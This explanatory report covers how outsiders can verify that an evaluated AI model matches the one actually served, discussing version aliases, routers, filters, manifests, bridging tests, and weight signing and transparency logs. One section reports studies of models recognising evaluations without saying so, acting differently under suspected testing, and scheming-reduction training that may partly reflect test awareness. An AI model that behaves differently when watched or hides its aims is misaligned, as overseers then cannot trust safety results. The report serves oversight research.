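# Verifying That the Evaluated AI Model Is the Model Actually Deployed

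## What has to match between the evaluated and the deployed system

Before releasing a model, an AI developer tests how it handles dangerous requests, what harmful skills it has, and whether it misleads the people it works for. Outside evaluators sometimes run their own tests. The developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a document describing the model and the safety evidence about it. Regulators, business customers and researchers treat the card as evidence about the product people are using.

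That step assumes that the evaluated system and the served system are the same. The *evaluated system* is the exact model that was tested, together with the particular software around it. The *served system* is whatever model and software answer the public at a given moment. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how a developer usually trains a model, freezes it, evaluates it and deploys it, after which users interact with the frozen model for months. But most people reach AI through hosted services, which run on the provider's machines, and the provider can change nearly any part of such a service without anyone outside seeing the change.

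### One request through a hosted service

When a customer's program sends a question to a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), the request includes a model name. That name may refer to a *snapshot*, which is a single fixed version, or it may be an *alias*, which the provider can point to a different snapshot without changing the name. In OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the alias gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol, and chat-latest points to a recent ChatGPT model. OpenAI updated the snapshot behind chat-latest in June, August and October 2026.

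The request then goes to a *router*, software that decides which model answers. *Filters*, which are often separate models trained to recognise prohibited content (classifiers), also inspect the request. Filters and routers can act together. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the product fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when classifiers detected cybersecurity work. A customer who asked Fable 5 for help with an exploit could therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8.

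The provider may also put a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, before the conversation. In July 2026, Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its consumer site, claude.ai, made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. If the product is an agent that searches the web or edits files, the model also runs inside a *scaffold*, which gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to work.

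The deployed system may also differ in its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that define how the model behaves. Developers save many copies of the weights during training, called *checkpoints*, and release one of them. The copy on the server may also have gone through *quantization*, which stores each number at lower precision to save memory and money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares pairs of services that offered the same named model at different declared precisions. Given the text of eight answers, its test separated the two versions of Qwen3-235B perfectly, but those of DeepSeek V3.2 only somewhat better than chance. Different companies ran the two services in each pair, so quantization may not fully explain the differences.

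Sampling settings then control how random each word choice is, a filter may check the answer, and the service returns the text with a model name.

Checking only that the weights match would leave much of the system unchecked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 blocks certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted customers.

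A June 2026 experiment suggests how large the differences can get. *the name is not the model* sent the same 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview at the same time through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to other providers. Eleven AI models graded the answers. By their median verdict, the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. A later test compared two routes within OpenRouter that both reported the same dated version. An automatic count still found that the model accepted about 27% of requests on one route and a few percent on the other.

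The experiment covered one model name and one intermediary, with prompts built to provoke compliance. Individual outcomes were also noisy, with 36 of the 100 decisions flipping between two runs. The experiment shows that such gaps exist, but not how common they are. It also did not identify what caused the gap. Switching off Google's adjustable safety filters made almost no difference, so the cause could be a hidden prompt, some other setting or different weights.

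### The chain of custody

In a criminal case, the chain of custody is the record showing that the object in court is the one the police collected. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) applies this idea to AI evaluations. To know whether a test result applies to a served answer, an outsider needs the exact version that was tested, the exact version that produced the answer, and proof that the two are the same. The model name in an API response is only the provider's assertion, not proof, because the provider could change the weights, system prompt or filters without changing the name.

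Verification can fail at the first step, identifying which model was evaluated. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores by category for models called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. According to Abraham and Bucknall, nothing in the card connects the two sets of names, so an auditor with full API access still can't tell which snapshot produced the published scores.

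The phrase "the evaluated version" can refer to several systems. For the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic tested final snapshots unless it stated otherwise, but chose between the two products according to the purpose of each test. Mythos 5.1 gave a better view of the model's underlying abilities, while Fable 5.1 gave a better view of what ordinary users would encounter. Testing a less restricted system than the public receives is a sensible way to look for dangerous abilities, but each result then needs a label identifying the system tested, because a single version number for the whole document would hide the difference.

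### Three causes of mismatch

**Ordinary engineering drift** occurs when routine maintenance changes the deployed system. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded both models. The model names did not change, and OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. Visual tests from those three days were therefore run on a system that is no longer deployed.

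The same can happen where a provider promises stability. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights behind a model ID, but says that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. The model behind an alias can change much more. Abraham and Bucknall reconstructed from DeepSeek's release notes that the model behind the name deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

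OpenAI announced its image fix. Without an announcement, the fix would have been a *silent update*, meaning a change that affects behaviour but is not disclosed with a named version and date. When the concern is drift, a provider's own records are useful evidence, because a provider acting in good faith has little reason to falsify them. Checking for drift mainly requires a complete log of changes and a rule for deciding which ones call for new tests.

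**Cost-saving substitution** means selling access to one model and answering with a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models at a discount or in countries the developers don't serve. It found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and it tested three of the services closely. Of 24 model endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to), 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

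Here the seller's records are much weaker evidence, and a buyer has to test the answers. The test must detect a different model without flagging every harmless change in settings. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small change in sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, 8% of the time. A seller can make detection harder by substituting another model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats substitution on a small share of requests as the difficult case, since it saves the seller money while leaving most answers genuine.

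**Deliberate deception** would mean showing evaluators one system and the public another, or falsifying the records that connect them. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that people outside the leading AI companies have no reliable way to tell whether the companies' safety claims are true. Outside testing is weaker against a deceptive provider, which can recognise an auditor's account or style of question and send only those requests to the approved model. The provider could also falsify its logs, since it writes them. The evidence has to come from a source the provider can't secretly alter, such as a signed hardware report of what a machine has loaded or an inspector with access to the machines.

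All three can look alike from outside. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a drop in performance as no more than a difference, and speak of evidence for substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model. Even then, they make no claim about what the operator intended.

### What outsiders could check in 2026

Abraham and Bucknall measured how much of the chain is publicly visible. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine developers with their own APIs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which run models from several developers. The 29 questions for developers cover topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement of old models and the link between evaluations and served versions. Yes-or-no questions earn 0 or 1 point and numerical questions up to 3, for a maximum of 37. The evidence comes from public documents,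 terms of service and ordinary API access, and every score cites a source passage.

The developers averaged 16.4 points, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Meta kept its API behind a waiting list for parts of the study, so its score partly reflects restricted access. The individual counts are more informative than the totals:

| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
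| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| A documented way to pin one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 |
| An evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A link from an API response to the evaluation describing it | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

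Much of the safety testing is public, but outsiders can't link the results to the model being served. Anthropic came closest to making this possible. It uses fixed model IDs and reports in its Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But the link is only partial, because some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards.

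The zero for linking responses to evaluations depends on a strict reading of the question. A customer can match Anthropic's model ID to the name on a system card, but can't check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind that ID are the ones that were evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall require that check. The strict reading seems right for safety evidence, because under the looser one the customer has to trust the label.

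Chatbot users get even less information. None of the seven developers with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running. Six of the nine developers also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage it. The host Replicate already provides part of the solution. It identifies each deployment by a hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, and keeps older versions available. Abraham and Bucknall also propose which events should trigger disclosure or new testing.

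One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score and whether similar cases were scored consistently, but did not score the developers independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. This lack of a measure matters most for the totals and for questions that need judgement. The zeros are more reliable because a single counterexample would overturn any of them, and Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages and software references for one.

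A second review, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reached the same result. None of the 13 providers whose public documentation it covers (seven developers and six hosts) met its full chain-of-custody criterion. The documents did not consistently provide a versioned name for the evaluated system, a version identifier visible through the API, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows an earlier safety claim.

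The ICML paper adds four small probes of live services. The first examined responses that redirect a user on safety grounds without refusing outright, which a simple count of refusals would miss. The second compared endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, the third compared languages within a single deployment, and the fourth repeated a deterministic test over 30 days. Behaviour varied in all four probes. The paper does not name causes, and could not, because nothing public ties the service to a specific evaluated system. Without that, nobody outside can tell whether a variation came from the weights, the software around them, or something the original evaluation already covered.

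Both reviews assess only public evidence. A developer could have an excellent internal record of every change and still score zero on these questions. A regulator with the power to demand that record could check much more than a customer could.

### What a match leaves open

A proven match holds only for a particular moment. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML 2026 paper, offers a proof that testing a model's visible responses cannot reliably show whether it will stay aligned (here, safe and honest) after an update. Good results for one version therefore don't guarantee good results for the next, however small the change looks. A model that keeps learning from its users would be even harder to verify, because there would be no frozen version to compare it with.

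Even if the evaluated and deployed systems match exactly, the model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. It scored them by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any one provider's traffic.

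Models don't always say so when they notice they are being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it might be in an evaluation in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who searches transcripts for such remarks could conclude that evaluation awareness was declining.

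Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they act differently when they do. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the danger may also be easier to spot in scenes that look staged. In one episode, a model concluded that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where the right answer might be to refuse, but then carried out the hazardous instruction. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

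Training can also make a good result harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research on training models not to pursue hidden aims ("scheming"). Covert behaviour fell, but the models' awareness of their situation rose, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test. Such a model would correctly pass an identity check, because its weights would be the same ones the evaluators tested. Tests built from real traffic are harder for models to recognise, and OpenAI already builds many of its evaluations this way.

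## Recording exactly which system was evaluated

To check whether a running service matches the system that passed the tests, an inspector needs an exact description of that system. This description, called a *manifest*, lists every component and its identifier. Software companies keep similar lists, and vehicle regulators use software identification numbers to link a car's software to its approval. The EU also expects model reports from the largest AI developers.

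The manifest should identify each component in a way that suits its type. For a file, it stores a hash. For a prompt, it stores both a hash and the full text, so that people can read what changed. For a setting, it stores the actual value, because "default" and "latest" can mean something else a month later. Ideally, the test software writes the manifest as the tests start, so nobody has to reconstruct it later. Experiments show that a manifest reveals changes only to the components it lists.

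### The model files

The entry for the **weights** needs the name of the checkpoint and a hash of every weight file, because without the hashes a result could belong to any checkpoint from the training run. It should also list any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights loaded on top of the main ones, because they can change the model's behavior even when the main files match.

The **tokenizer** splits text into numbered pieces, called tokens, which the model takes as input. The manifest should store hashes of its vocabulary and splitting rules. A badly mismatched tokenizer produces gibberish, which somebody will notice, but a small mismatch might affect only one script or a few rare symbols, which the tests may not cover.

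For **numerical precision**, the manifest needs the number format, the conversion method, and hashes of the files before and after conversion. Otherwise a developer could test a 16-bit model and serve a 4-bit one under the same name. Customers usually can't look up which precision they are being served. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall studied, only Together AI disclosed precision for individual models. It listed OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq served the same weights without stating the precision.

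The **chat template** turns a conversation into a single string, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. A hash of the template file is enough to identify it. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the caller supplies none, so a tester who leaves the prompt blank may be testing a model with instructions they never saw.

### Prompts, tools and filters

The **system prompt** entry should contain the text as the model received it, after the software filled in details such as the date. Safety results have depended on this text for other models as well as Claude Opus 5. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the model responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, as well as room for improvement in child safety. It largely dealt with these problems by updating the claude.ai system prompt, so a business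 using the API with its own prompt can't assume it will get the improved behaviour.

Outsiders can check this entry if the developer publishes its system prompts. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published them for its chat products. Willison turned Anthropic's archive, which goes back to July 2024, into a dated version history that shows the edits between models.

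For **tools**, the manifest should store the descriptions shown to the model, each tool's version and permissions, and the version of the scaffold. The scaffold can greatly change a result. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), a Chinese translation, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one on a task that involves speeding up low-level code. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human work, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental scaffold.

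**Retrieval sources** are the documents or web pages a system can look up. A hash can identify a fixed collection. For the live web, which can't be hashed, the record needs the search provider, the dates, any blocked sites and copies of the pages the model opened. If someone posts the test answers online, a later run could score higher even if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes the blocklists for two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp.

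The manifest should list each **filter**'s version, the score at which it blocks a request, and what happens after a block. Filters may make a system less safe. The blogger thezvi noted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that safeguards worsened Opus 4.7's results in tests where attackers tried to hijack it while it operated a computer, an effect Anthropic noticed but couldn't explain. Filters also differ between sellers. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI models by default, and Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent in OpenAI's own API.

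**Router rules** need a version number, a list of the models the router can choose and the conditions for choosing each one. The test log should also show which model gave each answer. Otherwise a cybersecurity score for Fable 5 could be based partly on answers from Opus 4.8, its fallback model.

### Settings and serving software

**Sampling settings** include the temperature, any cutoff on unlikely words, the length limit, the random seed and the number of attempts per prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so reports of "5%" and "40%" could describe the same model. Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero reduces variation within one snapshot, but it doesn't stop the provider from replacing the snapshot.

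The **reasoning budget** limits how long the model can think and work before answering. The manifest should include the effort level, the token limit and any time limit. Defaults can change. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), reported that Anthropic was changing the default reasoning level in Claude Code, its coding tool, along with the new model. Written descriptions can also be wrong. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget".

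**Serving software** runs the model on the provider's machines. The manifest should record its exact build, the type of chip and the code that prepares images. Rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, so two setups with identical weights can occasionally produce different words. Serving software can also have larger faults. A version number for the image code would distinguish tests run before OpenAI's September 2026 image fix from those run after it.

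The tests need version numbers too. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic mentions fixing a bug that had affected averages in its earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, so those averages changed although the model did not.

### Why developers test something other than the release

Developers often have good reasons to test a version other than the one they release, so a manifest for the release won't describe the system used in every test. In the Opus 4.7 card, the chemical and biological weapons tests depart in three ways from the general rule of testing the final snapshot with its safeguards on.

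One reason is that expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, takes a long time, so Anthropic ran it on an earlier snapshot. It chose that snapshot using automated test results and its knowledge of how the snapshots differed.

The experts also used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the normal safeguards. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, testers learn little about what information it could provide. That information becomes the main concern if the safeguards later fail or a user finds a way around them.

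Finally, for the automated tests Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot, to estimate the most the model could do. This is cautious, but it makes it hard to link the score to the released model. Suppose five snapshots each have a true score of 0.78, and random variation between test runs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the five scores will average about 0.78 + 1.16 × 0.03, or 0.815. Testing more snapshots raises this average further, even if none of them is any better.

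This could matter for Opus 4.7. On one long virology task it scored 0.82, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Readers can't tell whether the released snapshot would have scored above 0.80 on its own. Using the high number is cautious for the release decision, but it makes a poor baseline for a later check, because a new score of 0.79 could mean that the service had changed or that the released snapshot had always scored 0.79.

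### Comparing the GPT-5 and Opus 4.7 cards

OpenAI's GPT-5 card has a more basic problem, since it doesn't link names such as gpt-5-thinking to dated snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall credit the card for reporting numerical safety scores and comparing versions and variants, but they classify its model names as labels for product families whose contents can change. Readers of the Opus 4.7 card can at least start with the final snapshot and look for exceptions, while the GPT-5 card gives them no snapshot to start with. A table matching the card's model names to those in the API would fix most of this.

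Anthropic's later cards, such as the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, specify the configuration for more of their results, but Anthropic still carries some results over from one product to another. The June 2026 card, for example, applied Mythos 5's attack-resistance findings to Fable 5 "by extension". By contrast, Anthropic's (2026) model report for Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a separate political even-handedness result for claude.ai with its system prompt. Such labels help readers, but they give much less information than a manifest, and readers can't use them to tell whether two systems with the same description are identical.

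### Bridging tests

A result from one version can still support a claim about another if a *bridging test* shows the two are close enough in the relevant respect. Drug developers use the term for a small study that lets them apply existing clinical data to a new population. An AI developer runs the same inexpensive tests on both versions, then repeats part of the expensive test on the released version. It should decide beforehand how large a difference to accept.

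A small test can miss a large difference, so finding "no significant difference" isn't enough. Suppose the developer will accept a rise of up to two percentage points in harmful answers. The earlier checkpoint gives harmful answers to 4% of 1,000 prompts, and the release to 5% of another 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about −0.8 to +2.8 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the bridge fails because the true rise could exceed two points. With the same percentages on 5,000 prompts per version, the interval narrows to between 0.2 and 1.8 points, so the bridge holds even though the difference is now significant.

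Whether a result carries over to the release also depends on the type of claim. If a helpful-only version can't complete a dangerous task, the release probably can't either, provided that the helpful-only version is at least as capable. The developer can check this by comparing the two versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. The helpful-only version's refusal rates don't carry over at all, since the developer has removed the training or filters that cause refusals. Good behaviour in an early checkpoint is weak evidence about the release if later training was meant to change behaviour.

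Developers apply the same reasoning to successive models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its policy required new tests only if a model was "notably more capable" than its predecessor. That meant either a gain on automated risk tests equivalent to at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic ran automated tests anyway to check its assumptions. The rule seems reasonable for dangerous abilities, but it is much less suited to catching a small update that makes a model more willing to help with harm.

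The Opus 4.8 card relies on a bigger inference from one model to another. Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions on chemical or biological weapons for Opus 4.8, and instead used its findings about the more capable Mythos Preview. It supported this with automated tests. Across nine general life-science evaluations, Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on one, tied on one and did worse on seven.

Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of the automated biological risk tests. In one, which tested whether a model could get DNA designs past safety screening, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic blamed the zero mainly on a grading script that had penalised a reasonable approach, and said it did not rely on this test for its formal risk thresholds. If the script was at fault, the test can't show which model is stronger, so it can't support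 applying one model's results to the other.

Automated scores also measure carelessness only indirectly, and chemistry experts had reported that Mythos Preview sometimes made careless errors that would cause an attempt to fail. The same card reports that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported, but that improvement may not extend to chemistry. Repeating a few of the expert sessions would have been a better way to find out.

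### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, the public leaderboard LMArena in effect ran a bridging test, and the result did not carry over. LMArena ranks models by having visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, which put the model in second place.

The ranked model was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a variant that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", but people could download only the standard version. Users soon noticed that the ranked variant wrote longer answers with far more emoji.

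Within days, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a custom model optimised for human preferences, and that Meta's reading of the leaderboard's policy did not match what LMArena expected. LMArena updated the policy, published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and added the downloadable model to the leaderboard, where it entered at around 32nd place.

The original rating was a real result for the experimental variant, but it was used to promote a different model with nearly the same name. If the leaderboard entry had included a hash of the weights, anyone could have found the mismatch on the first day by hashing the public files.

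### A sample manifest

The following manifest describes Heron 3, an invented model. The hashes are shortened; a real manifest would give them in full.

| Component | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Record | heron-3-eval-0041; test software created it on 14 October 2026 |
| Weights | Checkpoint 412000; 64 files; hash list 9f3a…e21c; no adapters |
| Tokenizer | Version 5; vocabulary 20c7…91be; splitting rules b84d…07f2 |
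| Precision | 8-bit weights, converted from 16-bit files 71bd…4a90 with converter 2.3 |
| Chat template | Version 7; hash c5e1…3d68; inserts no default system prompt |
| System prompt | Consumer app, 9 October 2026; full text attached; hash 0ea9…f714 |
| Tools | Web search 3.1; Python 1.8 without network access; scaffold build 5d20…7c13 |
| Retrieval | Live web, 14–16 October; 212 blocked sites; copies of all opened pages attached |
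| Filters | Input filter 12, blocks at 0.85; output filter 9, blocks at 0.90 |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0; answer limit 16,000 tokens; five attempts per prompt, all reported; seeds in log |
| Reasoning budget | "High" effort; limit of 64,000 tokens per answer; no time limit |
| Router | Rules 22; sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Heron 2.5; log names the answering model |
| Serving software | Build e63b…58d0; image code 4.2; eight chips of model X200 |
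| Tests | Harmful-request set 6; biology set 4; grading software 3.1 |

A second table covers the results that came from other versions:

| Result | Version tested | Link to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | The system in the manifest | Same system |
| Automated biology tests | Helpful-only versions of checkpoints 380000, 400000 and 412000 | Scores of 0.76, 0.79 and 0.74; 412000 is the release checkpoint |
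| Expert biology red-teaming | Helpful-only version of checkpoint 380000 | On 5,000 harmless biology tasks, the release scored between 1.1 points lower and 1.6 points higher (95% interval; accepted limit 3 points); two of nine experts repeated their sessions on a helpful-only version of 412000 |

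## Hashing, signing and registering model weights

The manifest for Heron 3 identifies the model's weights by a hash. If an inspector later computes the same hash from the provider's files, those files contain the weights that the evaluators tested. The inspector needs to know that the recorded hash is correct, so someone has to vouch for it and everyone has to see the same hash. Digital signatures and public logs help with this, but they can't show which files a provider has loaded.

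### What a hash does

A hash function computes a short number from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in ordinary computer text, but their SHA-256 hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

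Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Finding a substitute for a model that someone else has registered would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A dishonest developer could more easily generate many harmless and harmful versions before registering anything, then look for any pair that matched. That would still take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. Researchers have produced different files with the same hash using the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a registry should refuse both.

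### A 70-billion-parameter example

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes. The developer saves the resulting 140 GB as 28 files of 5 GB. A program hashes each file, then joins the 28 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 14 hashes, and then 7. The seventh is left unpaired, so it carries over to the next round unchanged. That round leaves 4 hashes, and later rounds leave 2, then 1. This structure is a *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, and the final hash is its *root*. The developer signs the root, which is 32 bytes long but depends on every bit of the 28 files.

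Suppose someone flips the last bit of one weight in file 17. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, this changes the weight by less than 1%, and a behavioural test is very unlikely to detect it. But it also changes the hash of file 17 and the five hashes above it, including the root. The other 49 hashes in the tree stay the same. The signature no longer matches the root, and an inspector can find the altered file by following the changed hashes down the tree.

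The tree also makes it easy to check part of a model. To prove that file 17 belongs to the signed model, a provider only has to supply that file and five other hashes (160 bytes), not the remaining 135 GB. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends hashing the files of larger models separately. Computers can then hash them in parallel, and customers who use only one of several file formats can check only the files in that format.

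### Tying the hash to a signer

A hash doesn't show who created it, so anyone who can replace a model on a download site can probably also replace the hash posted next to it.

A digital signature fixes this with a pair of keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A program combines the private key with the root hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact root hash. To check a downloaded model, a customer recomputes the hashes, compares them with the signed ones, and verifies the signature.

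The customer also has to know who owns the key. Traditionally, a certificate authority issues a certificate linking the key to its owner. But anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign malicious models in the owner's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training software proves its identity through a login system and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, so people can still check them after the certificate expires.

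CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as it is trained, because an insider could alter it before publication, and again when it is published. Evaluation often happens between those two points, so evaluators should compute the hash themselves from the copy they test. A hash that the developer supplies afterwards shows only which model the developer says the evaluators tested.

### Showing everyone the same version

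A developer could still sign two different models as "Heron 3", give one to the regulator and serve the other to the public. Both signatures would be valid. A *transparency log* makes this much harder to hide. It is a public list of signings that the operator can add to but can't otherwise alter without detection.

The log is itself a hash tree, with one entry at the bottom for each signing. *Verifiable data structures*, transparency.dev's guide to such logs, describes two checks. In an *inclusion proof*, a customer hashes an entry, combines it with neighbouring hashes from the log up the tree, and compares the result with the published root. A match proves that the entry is in the log. In a *consistency proof*, the customer uses an old root to check that the current log still contains all the earlier entries in the same order. Customers must keep their own copies of old roots, because otherwise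 the operator could alter an entry and rebuild the tree undetected.

The operator could also run two logs, showing one to the regulator and the other to customers. The Austrian security centre A-SIT calls this a split-view attack and lists several defences. One is "gossip", in which users compare the roots they have received. Another is the use of "witnesses", independent organisations that check the log. A witness countersigns a new root only if it extends the last one the witness saw. If customers accept only countersigned roots, the operator can't maintain two histories without the help of dishonest witnesses.

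When Google announced the first stable version of a model-signing library in 2025, it wrote that Sigstore's log rules out split-view attacks, so that every user gets the same model. That claim was too strong, because the log did not yet have built-in witnessing, which helps detect such attacks. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, which announced a new version of the log later that year, described the feature as still to come.

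A well-run log only makes a second signing visible, so somebody has to look for it. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, warns that people often forget one or more of the necessary checks, and separates checks on the operator from the check that the entries are safe to rely on. For AI models, a regulator could run a program that raises an alarm whenever a second root appears under an existing version name.

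### The OpenSSF format and its users

The library that Google announced came from an Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) project with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. In June 2025 the project turned its signature format into a specification. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file containing a list of the model's files, a hash for each, and one signature over the whole list. The list can include tokenizers and configuration files as well as weights.

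Signing the list as a unit matters because if each file were signed separately, someone could combine weights from one version with a tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on IBM's small Granite 3.2 model. Verification succeeds at first but fails after the tester deletes one configuration file, even though the weights haven't changed.

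NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue. The signed examples in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* include a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Customers check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but doesn't link it to the copy that Meta tested for safety.

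IBM signs its Granite language models, though IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls the feature experimental. For versions up to 4.2, customers verify a Sigstore signature tied to an IBM email address. From version 5.0, they use a certificate chain leading to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which the model-sharing site Kaggle signed each model automatically at upload, using the uploader's identity, and Sigstore logged every signing.

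Customers who follow NVIDIA's instructions or IBM's newer ones check a certificate but don't look up a public log. This is enough to detect a tampered download, but it wouldn't reveal that the publisher had signed a second version for someone else. All three cases also involve downloadable models. A customer of a hosted service receives only text and has no file to hash.

### Attaching test results to a hash

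A signed statement can also attach evidence to a model. CoSAI describes claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", where P could be a benchmark score. A safety claim about Heron 3 might be that a named laboratory ran harmful-request set 6 on the weights with hash 9f3a…e21c and found 1.2% of the answers harmful. Nobody could change the score or move it to other weights without invalidating the signature. Other laboratories could sign their own claims about the same hash, so the developer wouldn't control the whole record.

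For results that depend on prompts and filters, the claim should refer to a hash of the full manifest. Otherwise a provider could keep the approved weights, remove a filter, and still present the old refusal score with a valid signature.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a checkpoint that reads such claims before a company uses a model. It would verify the signatures, scan the files for malicious code, and then allow, quarantine or block the model. The position paper includes a plan for testing the idea but doesn't yet show how well the checkpoint would work.

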